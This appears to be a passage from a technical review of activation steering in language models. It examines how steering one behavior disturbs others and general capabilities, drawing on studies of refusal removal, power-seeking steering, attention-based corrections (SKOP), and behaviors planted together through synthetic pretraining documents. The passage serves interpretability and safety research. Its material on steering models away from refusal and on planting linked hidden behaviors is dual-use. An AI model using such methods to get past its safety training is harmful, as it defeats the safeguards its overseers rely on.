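Prompting the model only to be curious reduced its empathy, but prompting it to be both curious and empathetic increased both. The two traits are therefore compatible, and the coupling between them is a tendency of the model, possibly learned from text in which curious people ask questions instead of offering comfort.

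Concision and expertise seem to conflict, and Cho and colleagues suggest that sounding expert takes a minimum length. But their results could also be explained by Llama not following the instruction. It scored 48% and 71% whether it was told to be both concise and expert or only expert, so it seems to have ignored the word "concise". A person can be both brief and expert, and a better model might be too.

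The same comparison applies to the abortion feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, gave the unsteered model opinions on abortion through a prompt and asked it about immigration. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the prompt described general support for abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when it described general opposition. This 35-point difference is larger than the 21.6-point difference from steering.

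So the effect on immigration doesn't require anything unusual about the feature, because the two opinions tend to occur together in political writing, and a model that takes on one will often take on the other. The wording of the prompts makes a big difference, though. The share was 40.9% with prompts for strong support and 48.5% with prompts for strong opposition. The link between gender bias and age bias is harder to explain by what people usually write, and the appendix has no such comparison for it.

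Ong and colleagues could extend their measurements by prompting for each of the 67 behaviors and scoring the answers as before. Any effect that appeared only under steering would have to come from the vector or from pushing the activations.

### Two methods, one target behavior

A side effect can also come from whatever else a method happens to put into its vector. One way to check is to compare several methods with the same goal, as Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) did in *SteeringSafety*. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets covering nine areas.

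The study used five steering methods. DIM removes a difference-of-means direction from the activations. ACE uses the same direction but sets the activations' component along it to a typical value instead of zero. CAA adds a difference of means taken from multiple-choice questions. PCA adds the main axis of variation among the examples, and LAT does something similar at several layers at once.

Their first measure, effectiveness, is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

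effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

Here y is the score before steering and y′ the score after, and the average runs over the target datasets. The second measure covers all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

The entanglement metric counts any off-target change, whether or not entangled representations caused it. Because the changes are squared, an improvement counts as much as an equal loss, and random variation also increases the metric. Suppose steering raises the target score from 0.6 to 0.8 and changes three other scores by 0.10, −0.10 and 0.02. Effectiveness is then 0.5, entanglement is about 0.08, and their ratio is about 6.

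These are the measured ratios for Llama-3.1-8B. A negative value means that the target behavior got worse.

| Method | Less refusal | Less hallucination | Less bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 7.91 | 0.33 | 4.19 |
| DIM | 6.70 | 0.30 | 5.61 |
| CAA | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.26 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| LAT | −0.29 | 0.20 | 1.42 |

No method is best for every behavior. PCA has the highest ratio for hallucination and one of the lowest for refusal. Side effects therefore don't depend only on the target behavior. If they did, the methods that work would have roughly equal ratios within each column. A method can also have a high ratio when its result is weak. LAT's ratios for bias were 7.05 and 8.37 in the other two models, even though no method achieved 20% of the possible improvement there.

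Siu and colleagues found that steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2% on average, while social behaviors such as sycophancy changed the most. Many studies of personas and honesty also found small benchmark losses. But Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that strongly changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions, and they limited answers to 64 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. Steering might lower scores more on a test of long calculations.

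The most informative case concerns two kinds of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. CAA and PCA both improved accuracy by roughly 50% on questions where the model tends to invent facts. On questions about a supplied text, PCA also made the model more faithful to the text, whereas CAA made it less faithful. The loss of faithfulness therefore comes from CAA's intervention and is not a necessary result of inventing fewer facts.

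One can think of each vector as the sum of a part b that produces the target behavior and a leftover r:

v₁ = b + r₁ and v₂ = b + r₂

The two vectors can disturb different behaviors because their leftovers differ, but that may not explain all of the difference here. CAA steered only the tokens after the user's instruction, while PCA steered all of them, and each method had its own search for the best layer and strength. Applying both vectors at the same layer, to the same tokens and with equal length would show how much of the difference comes from the vectors themselves.

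A side effect that appears with every steering method is more likely to reflect a real link to the steered behavior. Steering away from refusal with DIM and ACE, the two most effective methods, made models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. But both methods start from the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a link than agreement between two independently made vectors would be.

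The side effects also depend on the model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right, by more than 20 points at the extremes, though the concept of hallucination favors neither side. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, in which a model packs more features into its activations than they have dimensions, so that unrelated features overlap. Different accidental overlaps in each model would explain the opposite shifts, but so would different unintended content left in the steering vectors. Siu and colleagues say their data can't determine the cause.

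The measurements of 67 behaviors are also limited because they use only one vector per behavior. Steering initiative with a vector made from about 50 pairs of prompts changed 36 other behaviors. A second initiative vector, made from 50 new pairs, might change only some of those 36. The behaviors that both vectors change would be the ones worth tracing inside the model.

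## Does overlap between directions predict the side effects?

In the simplest form of entanglement, steering one behavior changes another because their steering vectors point partly in the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this overlap. It is the inner product of the two vectors after both are scaled to length 1, and it ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposite ones.

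If overlap causes the side effects, steering along a vector should change behaviors whose own vectors have a high cosine with it and should not change behaviors whose vectors are perpendicular to it. In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality steering, the vectors for nervousness and carelessness have a cosine of 0.601, and steering along the nervousness vector alone also changed carelessness, though less than nervousness. This result fits the prediction, but one pair of traits isn't enough to show that overlap predicts side effects in general.

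### Cosine on 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues measured the effects of about 50 steering vectors per model on 67 behaviors, which gave them thousands of pairs to test. They left out one behavior at a time, used the remaining pairs to fit a straight line predicting the side effect from the cosine, and applied that line to the pairs involving the omitted behavior. Cosine explained 6% of the variance in side effects for Gemma-3-4B, 1% for Gemma-3-12B and 19% for Qwen2.5-7B. Effects computed from two separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, so noise is not the main reason for these low figures.

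They also tried several variants of cosine. Whitening worked best for the two Gemma models. It rescales the activation space so that directions along which ordinary activations vary a lot count for less, and it raised the explained variance to 21% and 23%. Nearly all of this came from a single component that the steering vectors share, and without it the figures fell to 0.5% and 3%. So whitened cosine mostly captured a tendency of the whole set of vectors rather than links between particular behaviors.

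In Gemma-3-12B, removing the shared component from the unwhitened vectors instead raised the explained variance from 1% to 23%. Nobody could have known beforehand which variant to use for each model.

Vectors with a higher cosine to the refusal vector did not raise refusal more, although refusal is where people most often rely on cosine as a safety check. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the confidence intervals exclude anything above 0.19. A low cosine with the refusal vector is therefore poor evidence that a vector will not affect refusal.

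### Pairs with opposite effects

A more basic limitation of cosine is that it is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction whichever of the two behaviors someone steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Neither cosine nor any other symmetric measure can predict the sign of both effects correctly.

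Among the pairs in which each member significantly affects the other, 18% to 26% have effects with opposite signs, a total of 187 pairs across the three models. Ong and colleagues retested the 182 pairs that had enough data, requiring both effects to meet the same criterion, and 174 passed.

Asymmetry explains only part of cosine's failure, though. By their figures, a perfect symmetric measure could capture roughly 60% of the total squared effect (counting each vector's effect on its own behavior), but no variant of cosine came close to that.

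Steering two behaviors can have opposite effects on each other even if the model is entirely linear, as long as the direction that produces a behavior differs from the direction that represents its presence. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviors A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the later parts of the model read A along (1, −0.5) and B along (0.5, 1). Each vector raises the reading for its own behavior by 1. Steering A also changes the reading for B by 0.5, while steering B changes the reading for A by −0.5. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is 0, so it predicts neither effect.

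So the opposite signs don't rule out overlap as the cause. They suggest comparing the steering vector with the direction the model reads the other behavior from, rather than with the vector that produces that behavior.

### Following the push to a later layer

Ong and colleagues built a forecast on this idea:

predicted effect of steering i on behavior j = ⟨W·vᵢ, rⱼ⟩

The angle brackets stand for an inner product. The matrix W estimates what the activation at the steering layer becomes four or five layers later, and rⱼ is a linear detector for behavior j at that later layer. They fitted both to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model. Measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

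The matrix can reverse a prediction. Suppose the push is (1, 0) and the detector is (0.2, 1). Their inner product is 0.2, so the behavior should increase. If the layers in between turn the push into (1, −0.5), the inner product becomes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the behavior should decrease.

The table shows rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects for steering vectors that the method had not seen.

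| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine of the steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Detector without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecast with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Detector applied to the real change | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The method's forecasts scored 0.27, 0.34 and 0.37 when tested on unseen behaviors rather than unseen vectors. Similarity between the behaviors' written definitions predicted almost nothing (0.07 to 0.10).

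The forecast can also predict just whether a behavior will increase or decrease. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it was right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the pairs it ranked highest, and the difference from the forecast could be chance. An extreme cosine therefore helps somewhat in predicting whether a behavior will increase or decrease, even though cosine explains little of the variation overall.

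The forecast is weak at finding the largest side effects. Of the five behaviors it ranked highest for each vector, only 25% to 34% were among the strongest tenth of effects. Ranking behaviors by how much they change under other vectors did better, at 42% to 54%, but requires steering data. The correlations in the table cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors per model with reliable detectors. Across all 67 behaviors, the forecast's correlations were between 0.16 and 0.30, and in Gemma-3-12B it did slightly worse than the detector without W.

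Most of the remaining error comes from the detectors. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and used the real change at the later layer in place of W·v, the correlation improved clearly only in Gemma-3-12B. When they also refitted each detector to the measured side effects of the other vectors, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. This method can't forecast side effects, because it requires steering the model first, but the result shows that they depend largely on the change steering produces a few layers later. The directions that matter at that layer differ slightly from those that identify the behavior in ordinary text.

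The partial success of the forecast therefore suggests that much of the link comes from how later layers process the steering vector, rather than from the angle between two vectors at the layer where it is added. It doesn't show that the behaviors share components, because W and the detectors come from ordinary text. If thorough answers in that text usually also disclose uncertainty, a detector for one will respond partly to the other, and the forecast would reflect that association as readily as shared components.

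### Crowded SAE features

Duan tested whether overlap predicts the side effects of steering single SAE features. One predictor was crowding, the average absolute cosine between a feature's direction and those of its closest neighbors. The side effect was the number of features at a later layer that changed by more than a set amount.

In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, crowded features changed more of the later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M, a very small research model, predictors based on geometry had almost no success (0.09). The best single predictor in both Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B was the size of a feature's direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46, respectively.

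Duan then used combinations of predictors to pick features that should steer cleanly and features that should not, and steered both groups on new text. Relative to the size of the effect on the model's output, steering the features predicted to be clean changed 26% fewer later features in Llama, 13% fewer in GPT-2 and 4% fewer in Gemma 2 2B. Pythia showed no reliable difference, and the GPT-2 result was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests.

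The reduction in Llama did not appear with an SAE that had four times as many features, even though the model and layers were the same, so these predictors may partly reflect the SAE rather than the model. Crowding also reflects only how many features a push disturbs, not which ones, so even a strong correlation would not link a particular behavior to a particular side effect.

### Removing the overlap

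A more direct test is to remove the overlap and see whether the side effects disappear. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, did this for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B toward and away from each trait, and a judge model scored the answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. The effect is the difference between the scores for steering toward and away from the trait, at most 4 points.

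They compared several ways of reducing the overlap. One adjusts all five vectors together until every pair is perpendicular, with cosines below 10⁻⁸. These are the results for Llama.

| Steered trait | Effect, original vector | Largest side effect | Effect, perpendicular vector | Largest side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
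| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The largest side effects remained about as big as the intended effects. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that perpendicular vectors do not guarantee independent behaviors.

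That conclusion is right, but the procedure removes less overlap than the tiny cosines suggest, because it changes the vectors and not the model. Suppose two vectors are 60° apart, so their cosine is 0.5. Turning each outward by 15° makes them perpendicular, but the first new vector is then 75° from the second original one, so their cosine is still 0.26. If the model still represents the second trait along its original direction, about half of the overlap remains. The scale may also hide some of the improvement, since effects of around 3 points are close to the maximum of 4.

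Another of their methods takes the vectors in order and subtracts from each one its components along the earlier vectors, leaving it perpendicular to their original directions. With this method, steering Llama's conscientiousness still changed that trait by 3 points, but in the opposite direction because the vector had come out reversed. The side effect on neuroticism shrank from 2.9 points to 0.1, and those on openness and agreeableness were also close to zero. Extraversion still changed by 2.3 points, however, and the neuroticism vector still changed agreeableness by 3.4.

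Bhandari and colleagues reject this method because the result depends on the order of the traits and can destroy a vector's meaning. Still, judging from the numbers, overlap seems to cause some of the side effects but not others. The numbers are rough because the questionnaire has only eight to ten items per trait.

Some of the interference may also come from what the traits mean. A model that sounds friendly and curious in an interview will tend to seem less neurotic, whatever made it sound that way.

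Removing the overlap also seemed to make the text less fluent. For extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering toward the trait and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering away from it. Bhandari and colleagues infer that the vectors share components necessary for fluent writing. If so, the vectors are entangled with a general ability. But the fluency scores for the original vectors come from an earlier study by the same group, so other differences between the experiments might explain the drop.

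In an audit of how steering affects jailbreaks, Li and colleagues found that removing the refusal component from their steering vectors reduced the disturbance to the model's safety but did not eliminate it.

Wollschläger and colleagues propose representational independence as a stricter standard than perpendicularity. Two directions are independent if intervening on either one doesn't affect the other in later layers, even through nonlinear effects. They found several refusal directions that meet this standard, so it is achievable at least within one behavior. Testing the personality vectors against it would be more informative than computing their cosines.

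### A link created by training

In all of these studies, we don't know why two behaviors are linked. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created the links themselves in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented three characters, each with two unrelated behaviors. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

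For each character, another language model wrote 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Hahm and colleagues mixed these with ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B to predict the next token, as in pretraining. Afterwards the model showed little or no sign of either behavior. But when they fine-tuned it on questions and answers that showed only the first behavior, the second appeared too. When they instead fine-tuned it on a similar behavior that was not in the documents, such as a preference for eagles, the second behavior appeared in at most 10% of answers.

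Steering had the same effect without the second round of training. Hahm and colleagues made a vector for each character's first behavior and used it to steer the model trained on the documents. At the best combination of layer and strength, the second behavior appeared in 60% of answers for Acaciawl, 90% for Quanquer and 70% for Ducky. The same kind of steering never produced the second behavior in a model that had not been trained on the documents. This rules out generic damage as the cause, as well as any link between the behaviors that existed before the training.

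The vector for the first behavior might have contained some of the second, because prompting the trained model for one also brings out the other. To check this, Hahm and colleagues extracted a vector for the second behavior at each layer and subtracted the first vector's component along it. Steering with the remainder still produced the first behavior in every answer at its best setting, and the second in 70%, 80% and 60% of answers.

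These percentages are the highest from a search over many layers and strengths, and each apparently rests on ten questions, so a difference of 10 points may be a single answer. The second behavior also appeared only within limited ranges of layer and strength. But overlap between the two extracted vectors can't be the whole explanation, since the second behavior persisted after the overlap was removed. The extracted vector may have missed part of the direction the model uses, as Ong and colleagues' detectors seem to have done, or the later layers may recreate the second behavior from the first.

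The experiment also makes it harder to distinguish shared machinery from co-occurrence in text. The same documents described both behaviors, which otherwise had nothing in common, and training on those documents was enough to link them inside the model. The owl vector may activate what the model has learned about Acaciawl, and later layers may then derive the love of acacias from that. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

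## Do steered behaviors and general capabilities run through the same components?

Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better when they traced the effect of steering to a later layer, which suggests examining the components it passes through before that layer. Attention is a good place to start because it controls which earlier words the model uses, and a model that stops using the right ones will fail at almost any task.

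Each attention step contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three short lists of numbers from the activation, called the query, the key and the value. It scores each token so far by comparing that token's key with the current token's query. It then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the values. Queries and keys therefore determine how much of the information in each token's value reaches the head's output.

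*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering that adds a vector to the queries instead of the residual stream. This makes the side effects much easier to trace, because within a head the added vector can act only through the attention scores.

### How a push on the queries moves attention

The score that a query q gives to token j is

s_j = ⟨q, k_j⟩ / √d′

where k_j is the token's key and d′ is the number of entries in a query or key. Steering replaces q with q + a·r, where r is the steering vector and a is the steering strength. The score becomes

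⟨q + a·r, k_j⟩ / √d′ = s_j + a·⟨r, k_j⟩ / √d′

The last term is everything that steering does to the score. But raising all scores by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. What matters is how much more token j gains than some other token m:

a·⟨r, k_j − k_m⟩ / √d′

Steering can therefore shift attention between two tokens only if r has a component along the difference between their keys.

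Suppose an attention head gives a score of 3 to the price in a math problem and 1 to an unimportant word. If these are the only two tokens, the price gets 88% of the attention. Adding 2 to both scores leaves that share unchanged. Adding 2 to the unimportant word's score alone makes the scores equal, and the price's share falls to 50%.

Luo and colleagues define a head's focus tokens as the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80% of its attention, and its tail tokens as the rest. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. Steering Llama 3.1 8B toward power-seeking at a strength of 4 reduced the focus tokens' share of attention by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases, where each case is one head at one generated token.

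Some of the steered model's mistakes look like a direct result of misplaced attention. In one GSM8K problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that it could not solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was missing. At a steering strength of 5, it wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11 of 100 problems, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. These claims can explain at most half of that drop. The other errors might also come from misplaced attention, but the answers alone can't show whether they do.

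Long texts provide another test because the more tail tokens there are, the more attention they can take together. Suppose one focus token scores 12 and every tail token scores 0. With 1,000 tail tokens, lowering the focus token's score by 3 reduces its attention from 99% to 89%. With 16,000, the same change reduces it from 91% to 34%.

Luo and colleagues measured this by hiding a fact in filler text and steering the model to put its answer in quotation marks. With 1,000 tokens of text, the steered model found the fact 99.5% of the time. With 16,000 tokens, it found the fact 72.6% of the time, compared with 97.8% without steering. Steering did more damage in longer texts, as the attention account predicts, but the test used only one model and one formatting instruction.

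### Two ways of correcting the vector

If misplaced attention causes the capability loss, preventing the misplaced attention should restore performance. Luo and colleagues first removed from the steering vector the directions along which attention keys vary most on ordinary tasks. Removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of this variation restored task performance but also eliminated most of the steering toward truthful answers.

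This suggests shared machinery, since the behavior and the capability loss both depended on the same directions. However, a push on the queries acts only through differences between keys, so removing the vector's components along all of those differences must eliminate both the behavior and the damage, whatever the behavior is. The result is still informative because such a small share of the variation was enough to eliminate both, which means that the vector worked mainly along directions that also distinguish many tokens in ordinary text.

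Their second method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), is more selective. It removes only the parts of the vector that strongly shift attention between focus and tail tokens, so attention can still move from one focus token to another. To find the harmful parts, Luo and colleagues ran the unsteered model on 4,000 prompts and collected the differences between the keys of focus and tail tokens. In the 20% of heads where the steering vector most disturbed the balance between focus and tail tokens, they removed the main directions of these differences from the vector, enough to cover 90% of the differences' total squared size. They left the vector unchanged in the other heads.

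The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored power-seeking from 1 to 4. ARC tests models on science questions, and HellaSwag tests their commonsense by having them choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Power-seeking | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
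| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept more than 95% of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues say it made the capability loss five to seven times smaller. Averaging the scores in their paper, including those on an instruction-following test, gives a loss about 8 times smaller for Llama and 4.6 times smaller for Gemma 9B, the other model they tested.

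The losses without SKOP are unusually large, probably in part because Luo and colleagues steered every head in every layer. Gentler steering would do less damage, leaving less for SKOP to prevent. GSM8K problems made up a quarter of the 4,000 prompts, which might have improved the GSM8K score. But with only instruction-following prompts, average task performance was still 52.4, compared with 55.5 for the full mixture and 26.6 without SKOP.

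### Shared heads, different directions

SKOP also shortens the steering vector in the heads it corrects, and a shorter vector might do less harm whatever its direction. Luo and colleagues tested this by shortening the original vectors in those heads to the same length without changing their direction. Truthfulness was almost equal, at 64.5 for the shortened vectors and 64.1 for SKOP. But the average score on HellaSwag and GSM8K fell from 72.9 without steering to 36.4 with the shortened vectors and only to 62.6 with SKOP, so the vectors' length can't explain the difference.

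They also split the vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and steered with each separately. In this experiment they steered only the 20% of heads that SKOP corrects, so the untouched heads can't account for the result.

| Steering in the corrected heads only | Truthfulness | Average of HellaSwag and GSM8K | Focus tokens lose at least 10 points of attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
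| No steering | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% of cases |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The kept part produced 88% of the whole vector's gain in truthfulness but only 21% of its loss in task performance. The removed part hardly changed truthfulness and caused most of the performance loss. Lengthening the removed part made the model more truthful but lowered task performance by nearly 45 points. So the directions that harm performance can also increase truthfulness, but steering can increase it without them.

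Steering the heads that SKOP corrects raised truthfulness more than steering the same number of heads chosen for how well they distinguish the two kinds of example, but it also lowered task performance more. The larger drop in performance is unsurprising, since Luo and colleagues picked these heads because the vector disturbed attention there. But that criterion did not guarantee that the heads would also matter more for truthfulness. The behavior and the capabilities therefore share heads, but depend largely on different directions within them.

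When these heads were left unsteered, truthfulness reached only 58.2 and the average task score was 56.6, both lower than with SKOP, which confirms that the heads are useful. It is odd that steering more heads improved task performance by 6 points, and Luo and colleagues do not explain it. Chance may account for some of the improvement, because they used only 100 GSM8K problems.

SKOP also lets the model show the behavior and the capability in the same answer, which MMLU usually prevents. In one problem, the model steered toward power-seeking with SKOP correctly calculated that a pizza and tip cost $18, then added that precise payments help build influence. On the same 100 problems, its accuracy was 70% with SKOP and 53% with ordinary query steering, while the power-seeking scores were almost the same (2.43 and 2.50), so expressing power-seeking evidently doesn't require the model to be bad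 at arithmetic.

With SKOP, GSM8K accuracy across all the steering tasks was still 8.6 points below the unsteered model's in Llama and 12.6 points below in Gemma. The remaining loss could reflect an overlap that no correction can remove, but it could equally come from the 80% of heads that still receive the original vector.

Luo and colleagues also don't know how the corrected vector produces the behavior. They suggest that it mainly redistributes attention among the focus tokens, which would change a head's output while keeping its attention on important words. They have not tested this directly, and shifts in attention among the tail tokens might also contribute.

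### Refusal takes another route

The results for refusal look very different. *What Drives Representation Steering?* examined how adding a refusal vector to the residual stream affects the rest of a model. The study represents the model as a network in which each connection runs from the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, to the input of a later one.

To measure a connection's importance, the study compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and estimated how much the change passing through that connection favored the steered model's next word. It then kept only the most important connections and held all the others at their unsteered values. The share of the steering effect that survives is

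[m(circuit) − m(no steering)] / [m(full steering) − m(no steering)]

where m is the score of the steered model's preferred next word minus that of the unsteered model's. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, about 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Such a set of connections is called a circuit. The connections left out of it had almost no effect by themselves.

The study repeated this in Gemma and Llama with two other refusal vectors, both trained rather than computed as a difference of means. The three vectors had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore act through nearly the same components, which is another reason not to rely on cosine similarity.

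The three vectors are not fully independent. All three were applied at the same layer in each model, and some of the text used to train two of them came from a model steered with the third, the difference-of-means vector. Still, circuit size alone doesn't explain the agreement, because a random circuit twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

Attention scores play only a small part in this circuit. The study stored each model's attention weights from an unsteered run, then steered the model with those weights held fixed. This reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, and by 3% to 15% depending on the model and test set. Freezing the value vectors instead reduced it by 64%, and removing the steering vector from the MLP inputs reduced it by 45%.

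Steering in Luo and colleagues' study could work only by redirecting attention, but steering refusal almost didn't need to. The two studies added their vectors in different places, which can explain the difference. Luo and colleagues added theirs to the queries, where a vector has an effect only if it changes the attention weights. The refusal study added its vector to the residual stream, where it also reaches the values and the MLPs, and those routes are nearly sufficient for refusal.

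The studies also steered different behaviors, so the steering site may not be the whole explanation. Steering truthfulness or power-seeking through the residual stream might still depend on attention weights. Freezing those weights during steering would show whether it does.

Freezing the attention weights shows how much refusal depends on them, but not how much steering disturbs them. A refusal vector in the residual stream may still pull attention away from important tokens, even if this adds little to refusal. In that case, some of the capability loss would come through the attention weights, while most of the refusal behavior would come through the values and MLPs. One could test this by running the steered model on GSM8K with its attention weights fixed to those of the unsteered model. If accuracy recovered and the vector still induced refusal, that part of the loss would be separable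 from the refusal behavior. The refusal study measured side effects only through perplexity, so its results can't show whether this is the case.

### How concentrated is refusal?

The refusal study also looked for the entries of the steering vector that mattered most. Setting about 85% of the vector's entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama preserved most of the steering effect. If the side effects came mainly from entries that refusal doesn't need, these sparser vectors should have damaged general capabilities less.

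When Gemma was steered with the full difference-of-means vector, its perplexity on general text was 17.63. Setting 84% of the vector's entries to zero raised it to 20.07. At similar levels of sparsity, perplexity also rose from 15.79 to 17.40 in Llama and from 11.45 to 13.17 in Qwen. Zeroing entries makes a vector shorter, so these increases can't come from steering with a larger vector.

These results seem to favor entanglement, because the entries that carried refusal also carried the harm. But the study selected entries by how much they contributed to refusal, whereas SKOP selects directions by how much they disturb attention. Searching for the harmful entries instead might have found some that weren't needed for refusal. Some of the perplexity may also come from the tendency to refuse itself.

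*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examines the components before the steering layer, where the model builds its refusal direction. Across four models, 28% to 48% of these components accounted for 88% to 101% of the steering effect. Keeping about half of the dimensions within those components preserved 85% to 98% of the effect.

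The number of components is moderately small, but the number of dimensions is hardly evidence that refusal occupies a small, separate part of the activation. The selected half of the dimensions contains 95% of the direction's squared length. In a vector whose entries are random draws from a normal distribution, the largest 55% would contain just as much.

### Looking for a separate safety subspace

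*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) found no subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations, that was specific to safety. The search covered both activations and the weight changes made during fine-tuning, in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters.

For the weights, they took the difference between a base model and its safety-aligned version and identified the main directions of that change. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either math problems or harmful answers. In both cases, training was more effective when they kept only the part of the new change that lay along the main alignment directions than when they kept an equally large part along random directions. These directions seem to strongly influence the model's behavior, whatever the training data teach.

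In another experiment, they mixed harmful examples into the math data and removed the alignment directions from the resulting change. The model became less harmful but also worse at math. Removing the main alignment directions reduced math performance faster than removing random directions, but harmfulness fell at about the same rate in both cases.

To compare subspaces directly, they used a measure called Mode Subspace Overlap. For each of two sets of weight changes or activations, it takes the fewest main directions that cover a chosen share of the set's total squared size. The overlap is

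overlap = (sum of squared inner products between the two sets of directions) / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions, all of length 1 and perpendicular within each set. An overlap of 0 means that the subspaces are perpendicular. An overlap of 1 means that they coincide or that the larger one contains the smaller. For random subspaces, the expected overlap is the larger of k₁ and k₂ divided by the number of dimensions.

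Suppose one subspace contains the first and second axes of a four-dimensional space, and another contains the second and third. They share one of their two axes, so their overlap is 1/2. But two random two-dimensional subspaces of this space would also have an expected overlap of 2/4, so this overlap is no more than expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap would be about 0.0005, and an overlap of 1/2 would be far above chance.

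Ponkshe and colleagues found that every pair of weight changes they compared overlapped more than the random baseline. In the aligned models, the changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from math training. If there were a safety subspace, one might instead expect them to overlap most with a reversal of safety alignment. They also compared activations from math prompts and two collections of harmful prompts. The harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with the math prompts.

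This is evidence against an isolated safety subspace among the directions that dominate training or activations. Ponkshe and colleagues also conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but that doesn't follow from overlap. If all activations lay on one line, with harmful prompts at +1 and harmless prompts at −1, the two groups would have an overlap of 1, but their signs would still separate them perfectly.

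The measure can also miss a small safety component. If each subspace has 200 directions, one direction found only in the harmful prompts changes the overlap by at most 1/200, even if that direction controls whether the model refuses. Missing such a component matters because refusal steering works by changing a single direction.

The activation comparison may also exaggerate how much the groups share. Ponkshe and colleagues define the measure without first subtracting the average activation. If all texts produce a large common component, it will appear among the main directions of every group and raise their overlap, even though it has nothing to do with safety or math. The measure also compares only linear subspaces, so it can't detect a distinction that depends on a nonlinear combination of directions.

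### A small circuit can still be a shared one

A small circuit or a large overlap between subspaces isn't enough to establish whether refusal and general abilities use the same components. The refusal circuit contains only about 10% of the connections, but these could be among the ones the model uses most. In Gemma 2 2B, 50 of the 100 most important connections for the difference-of-means vector lead into MLPs, and another 34 lead directly to the step that chooses the next word. The model uses that step for every answer, not only for refusals.

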